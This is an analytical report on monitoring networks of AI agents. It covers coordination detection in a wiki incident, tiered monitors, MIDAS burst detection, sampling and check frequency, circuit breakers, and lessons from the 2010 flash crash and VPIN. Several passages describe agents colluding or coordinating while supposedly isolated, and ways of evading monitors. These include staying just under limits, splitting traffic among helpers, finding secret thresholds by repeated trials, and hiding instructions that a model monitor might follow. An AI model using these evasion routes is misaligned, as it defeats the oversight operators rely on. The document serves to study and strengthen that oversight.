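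A small example shows why the result was meaningless. Suppose agent X makes the first two revisions to a page, and Y and Z make one each. These form six pairs, five of them by different agents. If the program removes the pair that X made alone, all five remaining pairs are by different agents. After a shuffle, X's two revisions will usually fall on one of those five pairs, and the count of pairs by different agents drops to four. No shuffle can exceed the real count, so the test always points to coordination. If the program keeps all six pairs, the count is five before and after every shuffle, and the test correctly finds nothing unusual.

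The p-value should also have been a warning, because 1 in 2,001 is the smallest value that a one-sided test with 2,000 shuffles can give. Murtuza found the mistake only because the two counts were identical.

The corrected test lists pairs without using the names. It leaves out agents with fewer than five edits and eight general pages that almost every visitor edited. Including them would have raised the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513. Different agents made 24,052 of the 27,162 pairs, or 88.6%. This share is significantly lower than random names would have produced, which means that agents tended to return to pages they were already editing. If the 606 agents in the test had been equally active, random names would have produced a share of over 99%. The share was also below chance when Murtuza set the minimum at one, three or ten edits instead of five.

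### Why the statistic missed what readers could see

The posts show agents passing on answers, asking for the status of a round and directing others to a "LiveRelay page". The corrected statistic missed this partly because it counts pairs of edits, and the data don't include visits. An agent that builds a long list of links in ten edits creates 45 pairs with itself, while one that posts a single answer read by 100 other agents creates none. The baseline was also above 99%, which left less than one percentage point for any excess from coordination. Murtuza acknowledges that the test has limited power to distinguish moderate coordination from chance.

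The result therefore doesn't contradict the investigators. It shows that names, times and page titles may not be enough for a monitor when the important information is in the text, or when nobody records who read it.

A monitor that reads the text can also fail if it looks for the wrong words. Murtuza first searched for general terms such as "message", "send", "reply" and "contact", and found 33 revisions that contained communication. The number stayed at 33 after a correction added 3,175 revisions, including those to the front page, where agents had communicated heavily. Murtuza found this suspicious and sampled the posts directly. The agents had used words such as "relay", "cohort", "confirmed", "timer" and "urgent", along with round numbers and signatures. "Relay" alone appeared in 2,868 revisions. With these terms added, the search found communication in 4,320 of 13,692 revisions (31.6%),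 about 130 times as many as the first search.

Murtuza then checked 132 of the flagged revisions, and each contained at least one of the more reliable terms. This makes false alarms less of a concern but doesn't show how many messages the new list still misses. The list also may not work on other groups of agents. Those on the July board, for example, developed their own conventions, with words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP. An operator would have to sample new messages regularly, and could plant a few known ones to check that the monitor finds them.

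Several other results of zero turned out to be errors. Murtuza at first gave each revision only one label, so revisions showing four rarer kinds of behaviour were all counted under the broadest label. The program also matched none of the 5,217 recorded deletions to a page, because page names were written differently in two files. After the repair it matched 3,969. A filter applied too early had removed agents with few edits, which hid those that appeared only once or twice, as agents that return to restore a deleted page typically do. The corrected data contain 62 such restorations by 53 named agents.

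Murtuza also found that pages received about 0.6 fewer revisions on average in the week after a deletion than in the week before, and concluded that deletion probably suppressed activity. That conclusion is less certain than the tiny p-value suggests, because the moderator was deleting pages that agents had recently edited, and activity on those pages might have fallen anyway.

The signals remain rules of thumb and leave out some behaviour the investigators described, such as an attempt to impersonate the moderator. The data cover one incident over a few weeks, and Murtuza expects only the errors and their corrections to carry over to other networks.

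## Can monitoring keep pace with agents that act faster than people?

People can't read everything that a busy agent network produces. If 1,000 agents each send ten messages a second, that makes 10,000 messages a second. At 30 seconds of reading per message, keeping up would take 300,000 people reading at the same time, or 900,000 working in eight-hour shifts. Tomašev and colleagues write that a very capable system might also try to overwhelm its human checkers on purpose.

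A workable monitor therefore has tiers. Simple statistical checks run on every message, a small language model reads a subset, a stronger model examines the cases that the small one flags, and people decide the few cases that remain. In the table, each tier passes on 1% of what it receives. The time for the statistical checks comes from a published test described below, and the other times are invented.

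| Tier | What reaches it | Time for each | Capacity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 10,000 messages a second | 1 microsecond | 1% of one processor |
| Small model | 100 messages a second | 0.5 seconds | 50 copies running at once |
| Stronger model | 1 case a second | 10 seconds | 10 copies running at once |
| People | 864 cases a day | 10 minutes | 18 people on eight-hour shifts |

The cost falls in the same way. If a message has 500 tokens and the small model costs 10 cents per million tokens (again, invented figures), reading all of the messages costs about $43,000 a day and reading 1% of them costs about $430.

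This design has a weakness, because later tiers never receive the messages that an earlier one drops. If each of the three automated tiers passes on 90% of the harmful messages it receives, only about 73% reach a person. If the statistics pass on only half, at most half can reach a person. The operator should therefore also send a small random sample of messages straight to the stronger model, to estimate how many harmful messages the statistics miss.

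People also review cases slowly. While one person spends ten minutes on a case, the agents send another six million messages. If the harm can spread in that time, the system has to slow or stop the agents before the person decides.

### Counting every message

Statistical checks can cover every message only if the work per message stays the same as the network grows. The method in *MIDAS* (Bhatia, Hooi and colleagues, 2019) meets this condition. It processes a stream of links, each with a sender, a receiver and a time, and looks for sudden bursts of similar links, such as a flood of connections to one computer.

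An exact count for every sender and receiver would need up to 999,000 counters for 1,000 agents and almost a trillion for a million agents. MIDAS instead keeps approximate counts in a table of fixed size, called a count-min sketch:

1. The table has several rows of counters. In each row, a formula turns the names of the sender and receiver into the position of one counter.
2. When a message arrives, MIDAS adds 1 to that pair's counter in every row.
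3. To look up a pair's count, it takes the smallest of the pair's counters.

Two pairs can share a counter, so a count may be too high but never too low. Taking the smallest counter limits the error, because two pairs rarely share a counter in every row.

MIDAS uses one table for all messages since the start and another that it empties at the beginning of each period, for example every second. It then scores each new message:

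score = (a − s/t)² × t² ÷ (s(t − 1))

Here a is the number of messages the pair has sent in the current period, s is the pair's total so far, and t is the number of periods. Suppose a pair has sent 20 messages in ten periods, 11 of them in the latest. At a steady rate, the pair would have sent 2 in the latest period and 18 in the other nine, but it sent 11 and 9. The chi-squared test, a standard test of whether counts fit an expected pattern, squares each difference and divides it by the expected number. This gives 81/2 + 81/18 = 45, and the formula gives the same answer in one step. The result is far above the threshold of about 7.9 that keeps the chance of a false alarm below 1%.

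The guarantee behind that threshold applies to each test separately, so at 10,000 messages a second it would still allow 100 false alarms a second. Also, an alarm counts as false only if the pair's average rate has not changed. When an orchestrator starts a large, legitimate job, its rate does change, so the operator would receive an alarm that is correct by the test's definition but useless.

New links are also a problem because the first message between two agents always scores t − 1. After 1,000 periods, it scores 999. This would be useful where agents should have no contact at all, as in OpenAI's July evaluation, but a market forms new links all the time, so high scores would be common. The chi-squared test is unreliable when the expected count is as small as it is for a new link.

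The table also has to be large enough for the traffic. To keep its guarantee, MIDAS subtracts a margin from the current count to allow for shared counters. At the table size that Bhatia and colleagues used, the margin is 0.1% of all messages, or 10 messages in a period with 10,000. The burst of 11 messages would be reduced to 1 and go undetected. A table a hundred times as large would cut the margin to 0.1 messages and still need only a few megabytes of memory.

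A variant called MIDAS-R also counts each agent's total messages. It scores the link, the sender and the receiver and reports the highest of the three scores, so it can detect an agent that suddenly contacts hundreds of others once each.

Bhatia and colleagues tested both on 4.5 million connections from a 1998 evaluation of intrusion detectors. MIDAS reached an AUROC of 0.91 and MIDAS-R 0.95, compared with 0.64 for an earlier method. MIDAS took 0.13 seconds for the whole dataset, not counting the time to load it, while the earlier method took 84 seconds. Nearly every connection took a microsecond or less to process. But 60% of the connections were attacks, so the results are a poor guide to how many alarms would be false in a network where harm is rare.

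A burst gradually becomes the new normal if it continues. If the pair in the example kept sending 11 messages in each of the next ten periods, its score would fall from 45 to 3.3, below the threshold. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection in Edge Streams* (2020) describes a later version, MIDAS-F, which keeps anomalous links from distorting the counters in this way.

MIDAS's speed should carry over to agents, because the calculation is the same for any kind of message, but its accuracy may not, since the 2019 tests used computer connections and Twitter posts. MIDAS also can't detect two agents agreeing on something harmful if they exchange their usual number of messages. To detect that, the monitor has to read the messages or the agents' internal activations.

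Mohsin and Rahman tested a live alarm on their simulated committees in 2026, using a probe that scores the agents' activations. It caught 93% of collusion attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, though mostly by detecting which agents had been told to collude. Such a probe suits an early tier of monitoring because scoring activations the model has already computed adds little work.

### What a sample catches

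If a monitor reads a random share p of all messages, the chance that it reads at least one of n suspicious messages is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Suspicious messages | 0.1% read | 1% read | 10% read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 70 | 7% | 51% | 99.9% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |

Even a small sample is therefore likely to include part of a long conversation. The main message board in the July incident had more than 1,000 messages within a few hours, so a 1% sample would almost certainly have included at least one of them. But a single agent sending ten messages a second can send 300 in half a minute.

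Reading 1% of 10,000 messages a second would still occupy 3,000 people at 30 seconds per message, so a model has to do it. If the model flags only half of the suspicious messages it reads, the effective sample is 0.5%, and agents must send about 600 suspicious messages, instead of 300, before the chance of catching at least one reaches 95%.

Sampling works much worse when the evidence is spread over several messages. In the earlier example, three agents faked sales by passing almost the same money around a loop. A 1% sample of payments has a one-in-a-million chance of containing all three payments in a given loop. Sampling also distorts the interaction graph, because a link with ten messages has a 90% chance of being left out.

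The operator should therefore log every message and use sampling only to choose what the monitoring models read. It should sample whole tasks instead of single messages. If the monitor reads everything belonging to a random 1% of parent tasks, it has a 1% chance of seeing any given exchange in full, provided that the exchange stays within one task.

### How often the monitor has to look

Many monitors don't run continuously. A bank's risk software may recalculate its figures on a cycle, and a language model may review transcripts in batches. Nagaraj and Lee work out how often such a monitor must look to stop an agent before it crosses a limit:

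detection delay + reaction time < escape time

The escape time is the distance to the limit divided by the speed at which the agent is drifting toward it. The authors call this the Nyquist condition, after the rule in signal processing that samples taken too rarely can't capture a signal. The detection delay is

interval between looks × (½ + ln(1/false-alarm level) ÷ information per look)

The ½ is there because misbehaviour starts, on average, midway between two looks. The other term is the number of looks needed before the evidence is strong enough. Information per look measures how clearly a single look distinguishes misbehaviour from normal conduct.

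In the paper's example, a trading agent is 2 units below its borrowing limit and moves toward it by 0.1 units a second, so it reaches the limit in 20 seconds. The information per check is 0.2 and the false-alarm level is 0.001, so detection takes about 35 checks. A monitor that checks every 0.1 seconds detects the problem after 3.5 seconds. With another 0.05 seconds to react, it stops the agent when less than a fifth of the margin is gone. A monitor that checks every 30 seconds takes over 17 minutes to detect the problem, long after the agent has crossed the limit.

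With these numbers, the interval between looks can be no longer than about 0.57 seconds if the monitor is to catch an agent that takes 20 seconds to escape, because each look is noisy and the monitor needs many of them. Lowering the false-alarm level tenfold, to 0.0001, adds about 12 looks, which lengthens the delay further.

These values are illustrative, and an operator would have to measure a real network's drift and the quality of each look before applying the condition to it. The operator would also need a safety margin, because the actual delay in Nagaraj and Lee's simulations differed from the formula by about 14%. The condition also assumes that the misbehaviour continues. In this example, an agent that misbehaves for two seconds and then stops would usually go undetected, however long the monitor runs.

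A monitor's speed also depends on what it observes. The trading agent's attempted orders change as soon as its behavior does, but its borrowing changes only as the orders go through. If a safety control blocks some of the orders, the borrowing may look normal even though the agent keeps trying to place them. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend monitoring attempts before any control acts on them.

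Several monitors can share the work, and their timing then makes a difference. Suppose ten monitors each look once every 30 seconds.

| Schedule | Longest time without a look |
|---|---|
| All look together | 30 seconds |
| Evenly staggered | 3 seconds |
| Staggered, with a random moment in each slot | At most 6 seconds |
| Each looks at random times | About 31 seconds over a day |

An agent that knows an evenly staggered schedule can act between looks. Completely random looks are unpredictable, but over a day they are likely to leave a gap as long as the one left when all the monitors look at the same time. Nagaraj and Lee recommend the third schedule, which is hard to predict and guarantees a maximum gap. None of the schedules reduces the number of looks needed to recognise the problem, so staggering shortens the longest gap much more than the average detection time.

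### Models that watch other models

The middle tiers depend on language models that read other models' messages. To keep costs down, an operator will usually choose a smaller, and so weaker, model than the agents it watches. Tomašev and colleagues suggest this arrangement and add that having models critique their own critiques could help at higher levels of capability, but they report no experiments on either idea.

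There is a reasonable case for using automated monitors to oversee AI agents. Checking a claim is often easier than producing it, and a monitor can have information that the agents lack, such as logs from several companies. Monitoring can also involve narrow checks, such as whether a payment matches an order, which a weak model or an ordinary program can do reliably.

The case is weaker when the monitor has to judge the purpose of a message. A stronger agent may use a code or a technical argument that the monitor doesn't understand. If the monitor is a model that reads the message, the agent may also hide instructions in it that the monitor can follow. Tomašev and colleagues raise this danger for AI judges that decide whether an agent has fulfilled a contract, and say these judges need protection against manipulation. Counters like those in MIDAS aren't vulnerable to hidden instructions because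 they never process the text.

A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents matches their capability, but it may make the same mistakes and be vulnerable to the same attacks. It may also adopt the agents' viewpoint, as often happened in the July investigation.

Adding more monitors of the same kind soon stops helping much, because their errors are correlated. Nagaraj and Lee show that monitors' errors follow the same variance formula as agents' losses, so at a correlation of 0.3, five monitors are worth only 2.3 independent ones. Monitors that run on different models may also make similar errors. If those errors were as closely correlated as Kohli assumed for different providers' investment agents, no number of them would be worth more than about two independent monitors.

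The data that monitors read can matter as much as the models they run on. Five monitors with five different models will all fail if they read the same log and an attacker falsifies it. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, every monitor counts a coding agent's destructive operations but none records what the agent operates on. If the agent starts deleting from the main program instead of a test copy, but no more often, the count doesn't change. One monitor that recorded the targets would detect the switch, which even a thousand more of the existing monitors would miss.

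An attacker may also take over some of the monitors. If the system averages their readings, one compromised monitor can move the result as far as the attacker likes. The median, or middle reading, withstands this as long as fewer than half the monitors are compromised, but it needs about 57% more looks. In the trading example, detection would take 5.5 seconds instead of 3.5, still well within the 20 seconds available.

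### Slowing the network before stopping it

Because people can't respond within seconds, the initial response has to be automatic. Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers with graded responses, and elsewhere in the paper they add measures for a sudden growth in what the agents can do. Put in order of severity, the responses are:

1. Raise the cost of each transaction, or limit how many requests particular agents or one part of the market can make.
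2. Quarantine the agents involved and restrict their resources.
3. Switch off dangerous functions, such as tools that let agents modify themselves.
4. Pause all non-essential activity in the network.

A sudden jump in the agents' benchmark scores could lead to a quarantine, as could a rapid rise in transactions and the other triggers already described. The paper doesn't specify how to choose between a mild response, such as a limit on requests, and a full pause.

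A sensible rule would be to require more evidence for more drastic steps. Slowing a few agents for a minute does little harm, so an operator can accept many false alarms for that step. Pausing the whole network would stop useful work and might cause harm, for example if agents were managing hospital supplies.

Slowing agents also gives the slower tiers time to work. In the trading example, the monitor acts after 3.55 seconds, when 1.65 of the 2 units remain. If the monitor slows the drift to a tenth of its speed, the agent takes another 165 seconds to reach the limit. That is ample time for the stronger model and might be enough for a person already on duty. In a cascade, limiting contacts can lower the branching ratio.

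A halt has to cover work that agents have delegated. If the monitor stops an orchestrator but not the five agents it has delegated to, they may finish the harmful task without it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the market to track all delegated work and to have a safe way to resume it after a false alarm. Under their proposal, the network returns to full operation only after someone has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

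### The five-second pause of 2010

Financial markets have used circuit breakers for decades. One of their best-known tests was the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 9%, most of it within minutes, and then recovered much of the loss.

The flash crash began in E-Mini futures, contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that a fund manager's algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. Just before the pause, high-frequency trading firms, which hold positions very briefly, traded about 27,000 contracts in some 15 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings. A monitor that counted trades would have shown a very active market, although almost nobody was buying contracts to keep. The ratio of total trades to net purchases would have been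 more informative, and an operator could calculate the same ratio for an agent market.

The futures had fallen by more than 5% in four and a half minutes when an automatic rule at the exchange paused trading at 2:45:28. According to Drum (2010), trading resumed five seconds later and prices stabilised.

The timing suggests that the pause helped. In slides from that month, SEC and CFTC (2010), the two American market regulators, date the start of the rebound to the pause. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange and so isn't a neutral source, says traders used the five seconds to enter, change or cancel orders. The selling algorithm kept running until 2:51, so the seller's withdrawal can't have caused the recovery. More likely, buyers returned. Still, this is a single event, and nobody can know how prices would have moved without the pause.

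The pause also applied only to the futures. A second shortage of buyers was developing in individual shares at about the same time, and regulators later introduced circuit breakers for those as well. If agents trade in several connected markets, a halt in one may not stop the problem in the others.

Nobody had time to diagnose the crash during the five-second trading pause. The CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) appeared on 30 September, almost five months later. Tomašev and colleagues propose restoring full operation only after someone has classified the problem. A rule like this would have kept the market restricted for longer than turned out to be necessary, but a timer restarts trading even if the cause remains. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee judged that the pause had worked well but warned that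 five seconds could be too short after major news.

AI agents may need a pause of a different length, because five seconds is enough for a simple trading program to reset, but a language model may need longer to reconsider a plan. In the network of 1,000 agents, 50,000 messages could build up during a five-second pause, and releasing them all at once would create a new burst. The operator should discard outdated requests, then let the rest through gradually.

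Halts can also make matters worse by speeding up trading beforehand. If traders know that the market will close after a certain fall, those who want to sell have a reason to do so sooner, and their sales bring the halt closer, which economists call the magnet effect. In January 2016, China's stock exchanges introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and an early close after a 7% fall. On two of the first four trading days, prices reached the 5% limit and then the 7% limit within minutes of reopening, and the regulator suspended the scheme. Prices might have fallen that far without the halts, but the episode shows that a pause doesn't always calm a market.

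Agents could react to a known limit more consistently than people do, particularly if many of them run on the same model. An operator could measure this before relying on a circuit breaker by running the same simulated market several times, telling the agents about the limit in only half of the runs, and comparing how much they trade in the last seconds before the halt.

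## Which indicators can be trusted?

An indicator that triggers a circuit breaker can do harm itself, because every false alarm stops useful work. Before relying on one, an operator should be able to answer five questions:

1. How would a high reading lead to harm? Two supposedly isolated agents that exchange messages can plan an attack together. A popular search tool also stands out in the interaction graph, but its popularity hurts nobody unless the tool fails.
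2. Does the reading change early enough for someone to act?
3. Can the staff cope with the false alarms?
4. Does the indicator still work when agents change their behaviour, especially if they change it because of the indicator?
5. Has it worked on cases that its designers didn't use to build it?

An indicator can fail one of these tests and still be useful. For example, most price screens react only after customers have started to overpay, but they can limit how long the overcharging lasts.

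### Why most alarms will be false

The best version of the probe that Mohsin and Rahman trained on agents' free choices caught 45% of collusion attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In a network with a million conversations, ten of them collusive, it would catch 4.5 on average. It would also flag 1% of the 999,990 harmless ones, or about 10,000, so only one alarm in about 2,200 would be correct. At ten minutes per alarm, one person would need 208 eight-hour days to review them all.

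The same result follows from a general rule:

odds that an alarm is true = odds before the alarm × (recall ÷ false-alarm rate)

Here the odds of collusion before the alarm are 1 to 99,999, and an alarm multiplies them by 0.45 ÷ 0.01 = 45. The alarm is strong evidence, but collusion was so unlikely to begin with that the conversation is still almost certainly harmless.

For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 222,000 with no loss of recall. Such a low rate is also hard to prove. If a monitor raises no false alarms in n harmless conversations, its actual false-alarm rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence), so the operator would need about 670,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm. Mohsin and Rahman's main test had 1,900. Even if none of those raised a false alarm, the actual rate could still be about 1,600 per million.

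It is usually easier to change where the monitor is applied. If a price screen first picked out markets where one conversation in 100 was collusive, 31% of the same probe's alarms in those markets would be true.

### Combining signals

Another option is to raise an alarm only when two monitors agree. The table shows how this would work on the million conversations, assuming each monitor has a recall of 45% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

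| Monitors that must agree | False alarms | True alarms | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 2,200 |
| Two, independent | 100 | 2.0 | 1 in 50 |
| Two, with a correlation of 0.3 | 3,070 | 2.8 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Two that always agree | 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 2,200 |
| Three, independent | 1 | 0.9 | 1 in 2 |

Requiring two independent monitors to agree makes alarms far more believable, but it also cuts the expected number of cases caught from 4.5 to 2 of the ten. If the correlation between the monitors is only 0.3, most of the gain in believability disappears. An operator could instead raise an alarm when either independent monitor does, which would catch about 7 of the ten cases but produce 19,900 false alarms.

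Tomašev and colleagues make a similar assumption about their layers of defence, which they expect to be robust if the layers' failures are "largely uncorrelated". That condition is hard to meet because three different monitors could all flag an honest team for the same harmless reason. A team with a tight deadline, for example, may send bursts of messages, form a dense group and discuss a topic that nobody else shares. It helps if the monitors use different data, such as payments and activations.

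The operator can measure how much two monitors overlap by running both on harmless traffic. If each monitor had a false-alarm rate of 1% and their false alarms were independent, both would flag about 10 of 100,000 harmless conversations. If their false alarms had a correlation of 0.3, both would flag about 307.

### VPIN and the flash crash

The longest argument over a warning indicator for fast markets is about VPIN, the volume-synchronized probability of informed trading. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010) claimed in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’* that VPIN had captured growing danger in the hours and days before the crash of 6 May 2010.

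The mechanism behind VPIN is plausible. Market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, lose money when they trade with people who know more than they do. Heavily one-sided orders suggest that better-informed traders are active. If the losses drive market makers out of the market, few buyers remain to stop a fall. Easley and colleagues proposed a tradable contract based on VPIN so that market makers could monitor and manage this risk instead of leaving.

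VPIN measures how one-sided the orders are. In its early form, the calculation was as follows:

1. Divide trading into buckets of 40,000 contracts, about a fiftieth of an average day's volume.
2. Count everything traded in a given minute as purchases if the price rose, and as sales if it fell. If the price didn't change, use the previous minute's label.
3. For each bucket, divide the difference between purchases and sales by the size of the bucket. With 30,000 purchases and 10,000 sales, the result is 0.5.
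4. Average the results over the most recent buckets.

Easley and colleagues wrote in a 2011 article that VPIN had reached its highest level in the contract's history by 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the crash began. In *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2011), Andersen and Bondarenko recalculated it from the exchange's complete record of trades from January 2008 onward and couldn't confirm this. VPIN rose from below 0.40 that morning to about 0.53 just before the crash, and reached its all-time high only after the crash was over. It had already exceeded 0.53 on 26 earlier days (4.3% of earlier days), so an alarm set at that level would have sounded about once a month.

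They also found that VPIN rises when trading is busy, even if orders are no more one-sided. This happens because the second step gives all the trades in a minute the same label. Suppose a coin toss decided each minute's label. In a quiet market, where a bucket might take 40 minutes to fill, purchases and sales would mostly cancel out and the average imbalance would be about 0.13. In a busy market that fills the bucket in four minutes, it would be about 0.38, three times as high.

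When Andersen and Bondarenko grouped trades into blocks of equal volume instead of by minute, VPIN's link with trading volume almost vanished, and high VPIN readings went with *lower* volatility. The VIX, an older index based on option prices, generally predicted volatility far better than VPIN. VPIN's value also depended on the arbitrary point where the first bucket started.

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012), in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*, had meanwhile changed the method by introducing a new way to classify trades in bulk. They reported that VPIN was a useful indicator of short-term volatility. In *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014), their reply to the critics, they accuse Andersen and Bondarenko of attacking a methodology that they don't advocate, and claim that independent research supports VPIN. Andersen and Bondarenko (2013), in *Reflecting on the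 VPIN Dispute*, answer that VPIN adds no power to predict volatility once one accounts for current volume and volatility.

The critics have the better case on whether VPIN would have worked as an alarm. They also tested the newer version and found that it had exceeded its pre-crash level on 49 earlier days, even more often than the older version had. Some of those days may have deserved an alarm, since the period includes the 2008 financial crisis, and one crash is too little evidence to judge any indicator. But Easley and colleagues needed to show that VPIN added to what traders could already see.

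Anyone who designs an indicator for agent networks should have to test it against a simple one, such as the number of messages per minute. If a complicated measure of the interaction graph predicts trouble no better, the operator should use the message count.

### When agents respond to the indicator

Under Goodhart's law, a measure loses its value once it becomes a target. For example, if a circuit breaker limits each agent to 100 transactions a minute, an agent can make only 99, or divide 500 among six helpers so that each stays under the limit.

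If an operator removes all the agents that trigger an alarm and copies the rest, the network will gradually fill with agents whose conduct the alarm doesn't detect, even if no agent intends to evade it. Some of that conduct may be harmful.

The usual test scores may not reveal that colluders are evading a probe. Mohsin and Rahman's probe missed more colluders when the colluders knew about it. Their paper cites a similar experiment by Das and colleagues in which AUROC barely changed, so an operator tracking only AUROC would not have noticed the problem.

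Some indicators are harder to game because evading them means giving up the gains from the harmful conduct. Colluding sellers can easily get past a screen for stable prices by adding small random changes to their prices. But they can get past a reliable comparison with competitive prices only by charging less, so that customers no longer overpay.

### Should the thresholds be secret?

To counter this kind of gaming, Tomašev and colleagues want "dynamic and hidden metrics", which they compare to financial audits. They would withhold details of the monitoring systems from every agent in the market.

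Keeping a threshold secret works poorly if the threshold never changes. An agent can find a fixed limit anywhere between 1 and 1,000 transactions a minute in about ten trials, because each trial halves the range. The agent may get caught during some trials, but other agents can learn from the results.

Changing the limit is more effective, but it affects honest agents too. If the market draws a new limit each day, with all values between 50 and 100 transactions a minute equally likely, an agent that makes 99 will exceed it on 98% of days. An honest agent that needs 75 will exceed it on half of them. Its owner can't find out what it did wrong, and the only safe choice is to stay below 50. Outsiders also can't check whether the limits are sensible or whether the operator applies them equally to its own agents.

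The US Federal Reserve has had a similar dispute with banks. Every year it estimates how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession, and since 2020 the result has helped determine how much capital the bank must hold. For years it published the scenarios and results but only some information about its models. In 2025 it proposed publishing full documentation of the models every year and inviting comments on the scenarios and on major model changes.

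The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) argues that banks could plan better if they understood how each line of business affects their requirements. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, complained of "the absence of any meaningful appeals process" (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). Another governor, Stephen Miran, argued for outside scrutiny, saying the test had never faced the rigorous examination that disclosure would bring (American Banker, *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*).

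Governor Michael Barr, who voted against the proposal, predicts in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) that banks will move into assets whose risks the models underestimate, and will briefly adopt hedges that they couldn't maintain in a real crisis. If many banks buy the same favoured assets, the test could create a new systemic risk. Banks may also neglect their own risk management and rely on the Federal Reserve's models, creating what he calls a "model monoculture". He expects banks to object to the parts of a model that raise their requirements but not to the parts that are too lenient, so public comments will tend to weaken the test.

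Barr also points out that nobody can make a published model secret again. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) adds that the comment process was already making the test stagnate, because the Federal Reserve planned to freeze capital requirements at outdated levels instead of using the 2026 results.

The Federal Reserve approved the changes by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It expects requirements to vary about half as much from year to year without changing much overall (Bao Yilong, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese news report on the vote). Neither side has measured how much banks will game the published models. Barr notes that the Fed accepted in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not estimate the effect on capital.

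The argument for keeping limits secret is in one respect stronger for agents than for banks, because a bank needs time to rearrange its balance sheet, while an agent can test a limit in seconds. But an automatic halt based on a secret limit gives its target less opportunity to object than a capital requirement does.

In Bao's report, Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official, suggests that the test should no longer set capital requirements and should instead be a flexible tool for finding weaknesses. This points to a compromise for an agent market, which could publish the conduct it forbids, the penalties and the way to appeal, and hide only the thresholds that start an investigation. An honest agent that crossed a threshold by accident would face questions but no penalty. Automatic speed limits would be harder to fit into this scheme because they take effect before anyone investigates.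 The market could publish those limits and accept that some agents will stay just below them.

### How to validate an indicator

An operator can test an indicator by running simulations, planting cases, or checking it against records of past incidents. Each method covers gaps left by the others.

**Simulation.** In a simulation, researchers know which agents are harmful and can produce thousands of harmless runs to measure false alarms. But the harmful and harmless runs may differ in some other way that the monitor can pick up. Mohsin and Rahman therefore argue that a monitor's score shows that it detects a particular cause only if the two groups differ in that cause and nothing else, apart from what the agents write as a result. This is why they included agents that were instructed to collude but refused. Even so, no single comparison isolated the decision to collude, so they drew conclusions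 only where several comparisons agreed. They also registered one of their tests in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing the analysis that looks best afterwards.

**Planted cases.** The operator can also place its own colluding agents in the live network and measure recall, the share of them that the monitor finds. If it finds 20 of 50, the estimated recall is 40%, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%. The planted agents need strict limits on what they can spend or damage, and the staff who review alarms shouldn't know which cases are planted. The result applies only to tactics that the testers thought of, and agents that recognise a test may behave differently. Tomašev and colleagues call for continuous attack exercises of this kind inside the market, with a way to halt interactions if an exercise exposes a serious weakness.

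In a replay, the monitor processes the log of a past incident in order, using only the information available at each moment. Andersen and Bondarenko did this for the hours before the flash crash. Their count of 26 earlier days shows why a replay should also include quiet periods, since an indicator that was high before a crash may have been high on many ordinary days too. To avoid fitting the indicator to the outcome, the operator should fix the threshold before opening the log. It could set the threshold using records of the July message board and then test it on the German wiki. A replay can't show what would have happened after an alarm, because the agents in the log never experienced the intervention. It also fails if the log lacks the necessary records, so Tomašev and colleagues want standard logs that include prompts, tool calls and the state of the agents' surroundings.

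For all three methods, the test must be able to give a negative result, which the first version of Murtuza's wiki analysis could not do.

### The indicators compared

The last column of the table rates the evidence that each indicator detects or predicts harm. "Good" means the indicator worked on real cases outside the data used to build it. "Some" means it worked in simulations, on test data or on real events in hindsight. "Weak" means the results were poor or disputed, or that nobody has linked the indicator to later harm. "None" means nobody has tested it for this purpose.

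| Indicator | Data needed | Warning time | Main source of false alarms | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between isolated agents | Who wrote and who read each entry | Weeks, in the July incident | Notes that agents leave for themselves | Some: two real incidents, in hindsight |
| Actions missing from one of two logs | Two separately kept records | Almost immediate | Gaps in recording | None as a live alarm |
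| Bursts of messages | Sender, receiver and time | Seconds after the burst starts | Large new jobs; new links | Some: computer attacks from 1998, not agents |
| Concentration by owner or model | Market shares, owners and models | Long, but can't date a failure | Products that are popular because they are good | Weak: predicted nothing in Kohli's main test |
| Central agents and dense groups | Sender, receiver and time | Unknown | Orchestrators and ordinary teams | Weak: present in real networks, but not linked to later harm |
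| Curvature combined with message content | Message text or embeddings | About 10 rounds in attacks | Intense collaboration | Some: synthetic runs |
| Branching ratio | Times of failures, ideally with causes | Unknown | Outages that hit many agents at once | Weak: added nothing in Kohli's test |
| Fragility index | Agents' combined trades, volatility and price response | Long, but can't date a fall | Not measured | Some: one simulation |
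| Slower recovery | Times of failures, or planted errors | Early, in theory | Backlogs in human review | None |
| VPIN | Prices and volumes of trades | Hours, according to its designers | Busy trading | Weak: disputed |
| Prices above the competitive level | Prices, sales and costs | None, because harm has begun | Wrong estimates of costs or demand | Some: simulations and German petrol stations |
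| Unusually stable prices | Prices over time | None | Steady costs; settled competition | Weak: at least 33% false alarms in Lee's markets |
| Bid rotation | All bids, with names | None for the first contracts | Recent winners with no spare capacity | Good for human cartels, none for AI agents |
| Circular trades | Payer, payee, time and amount | None for the first loop | Refunds; firms that supply one another | None for AI agents |
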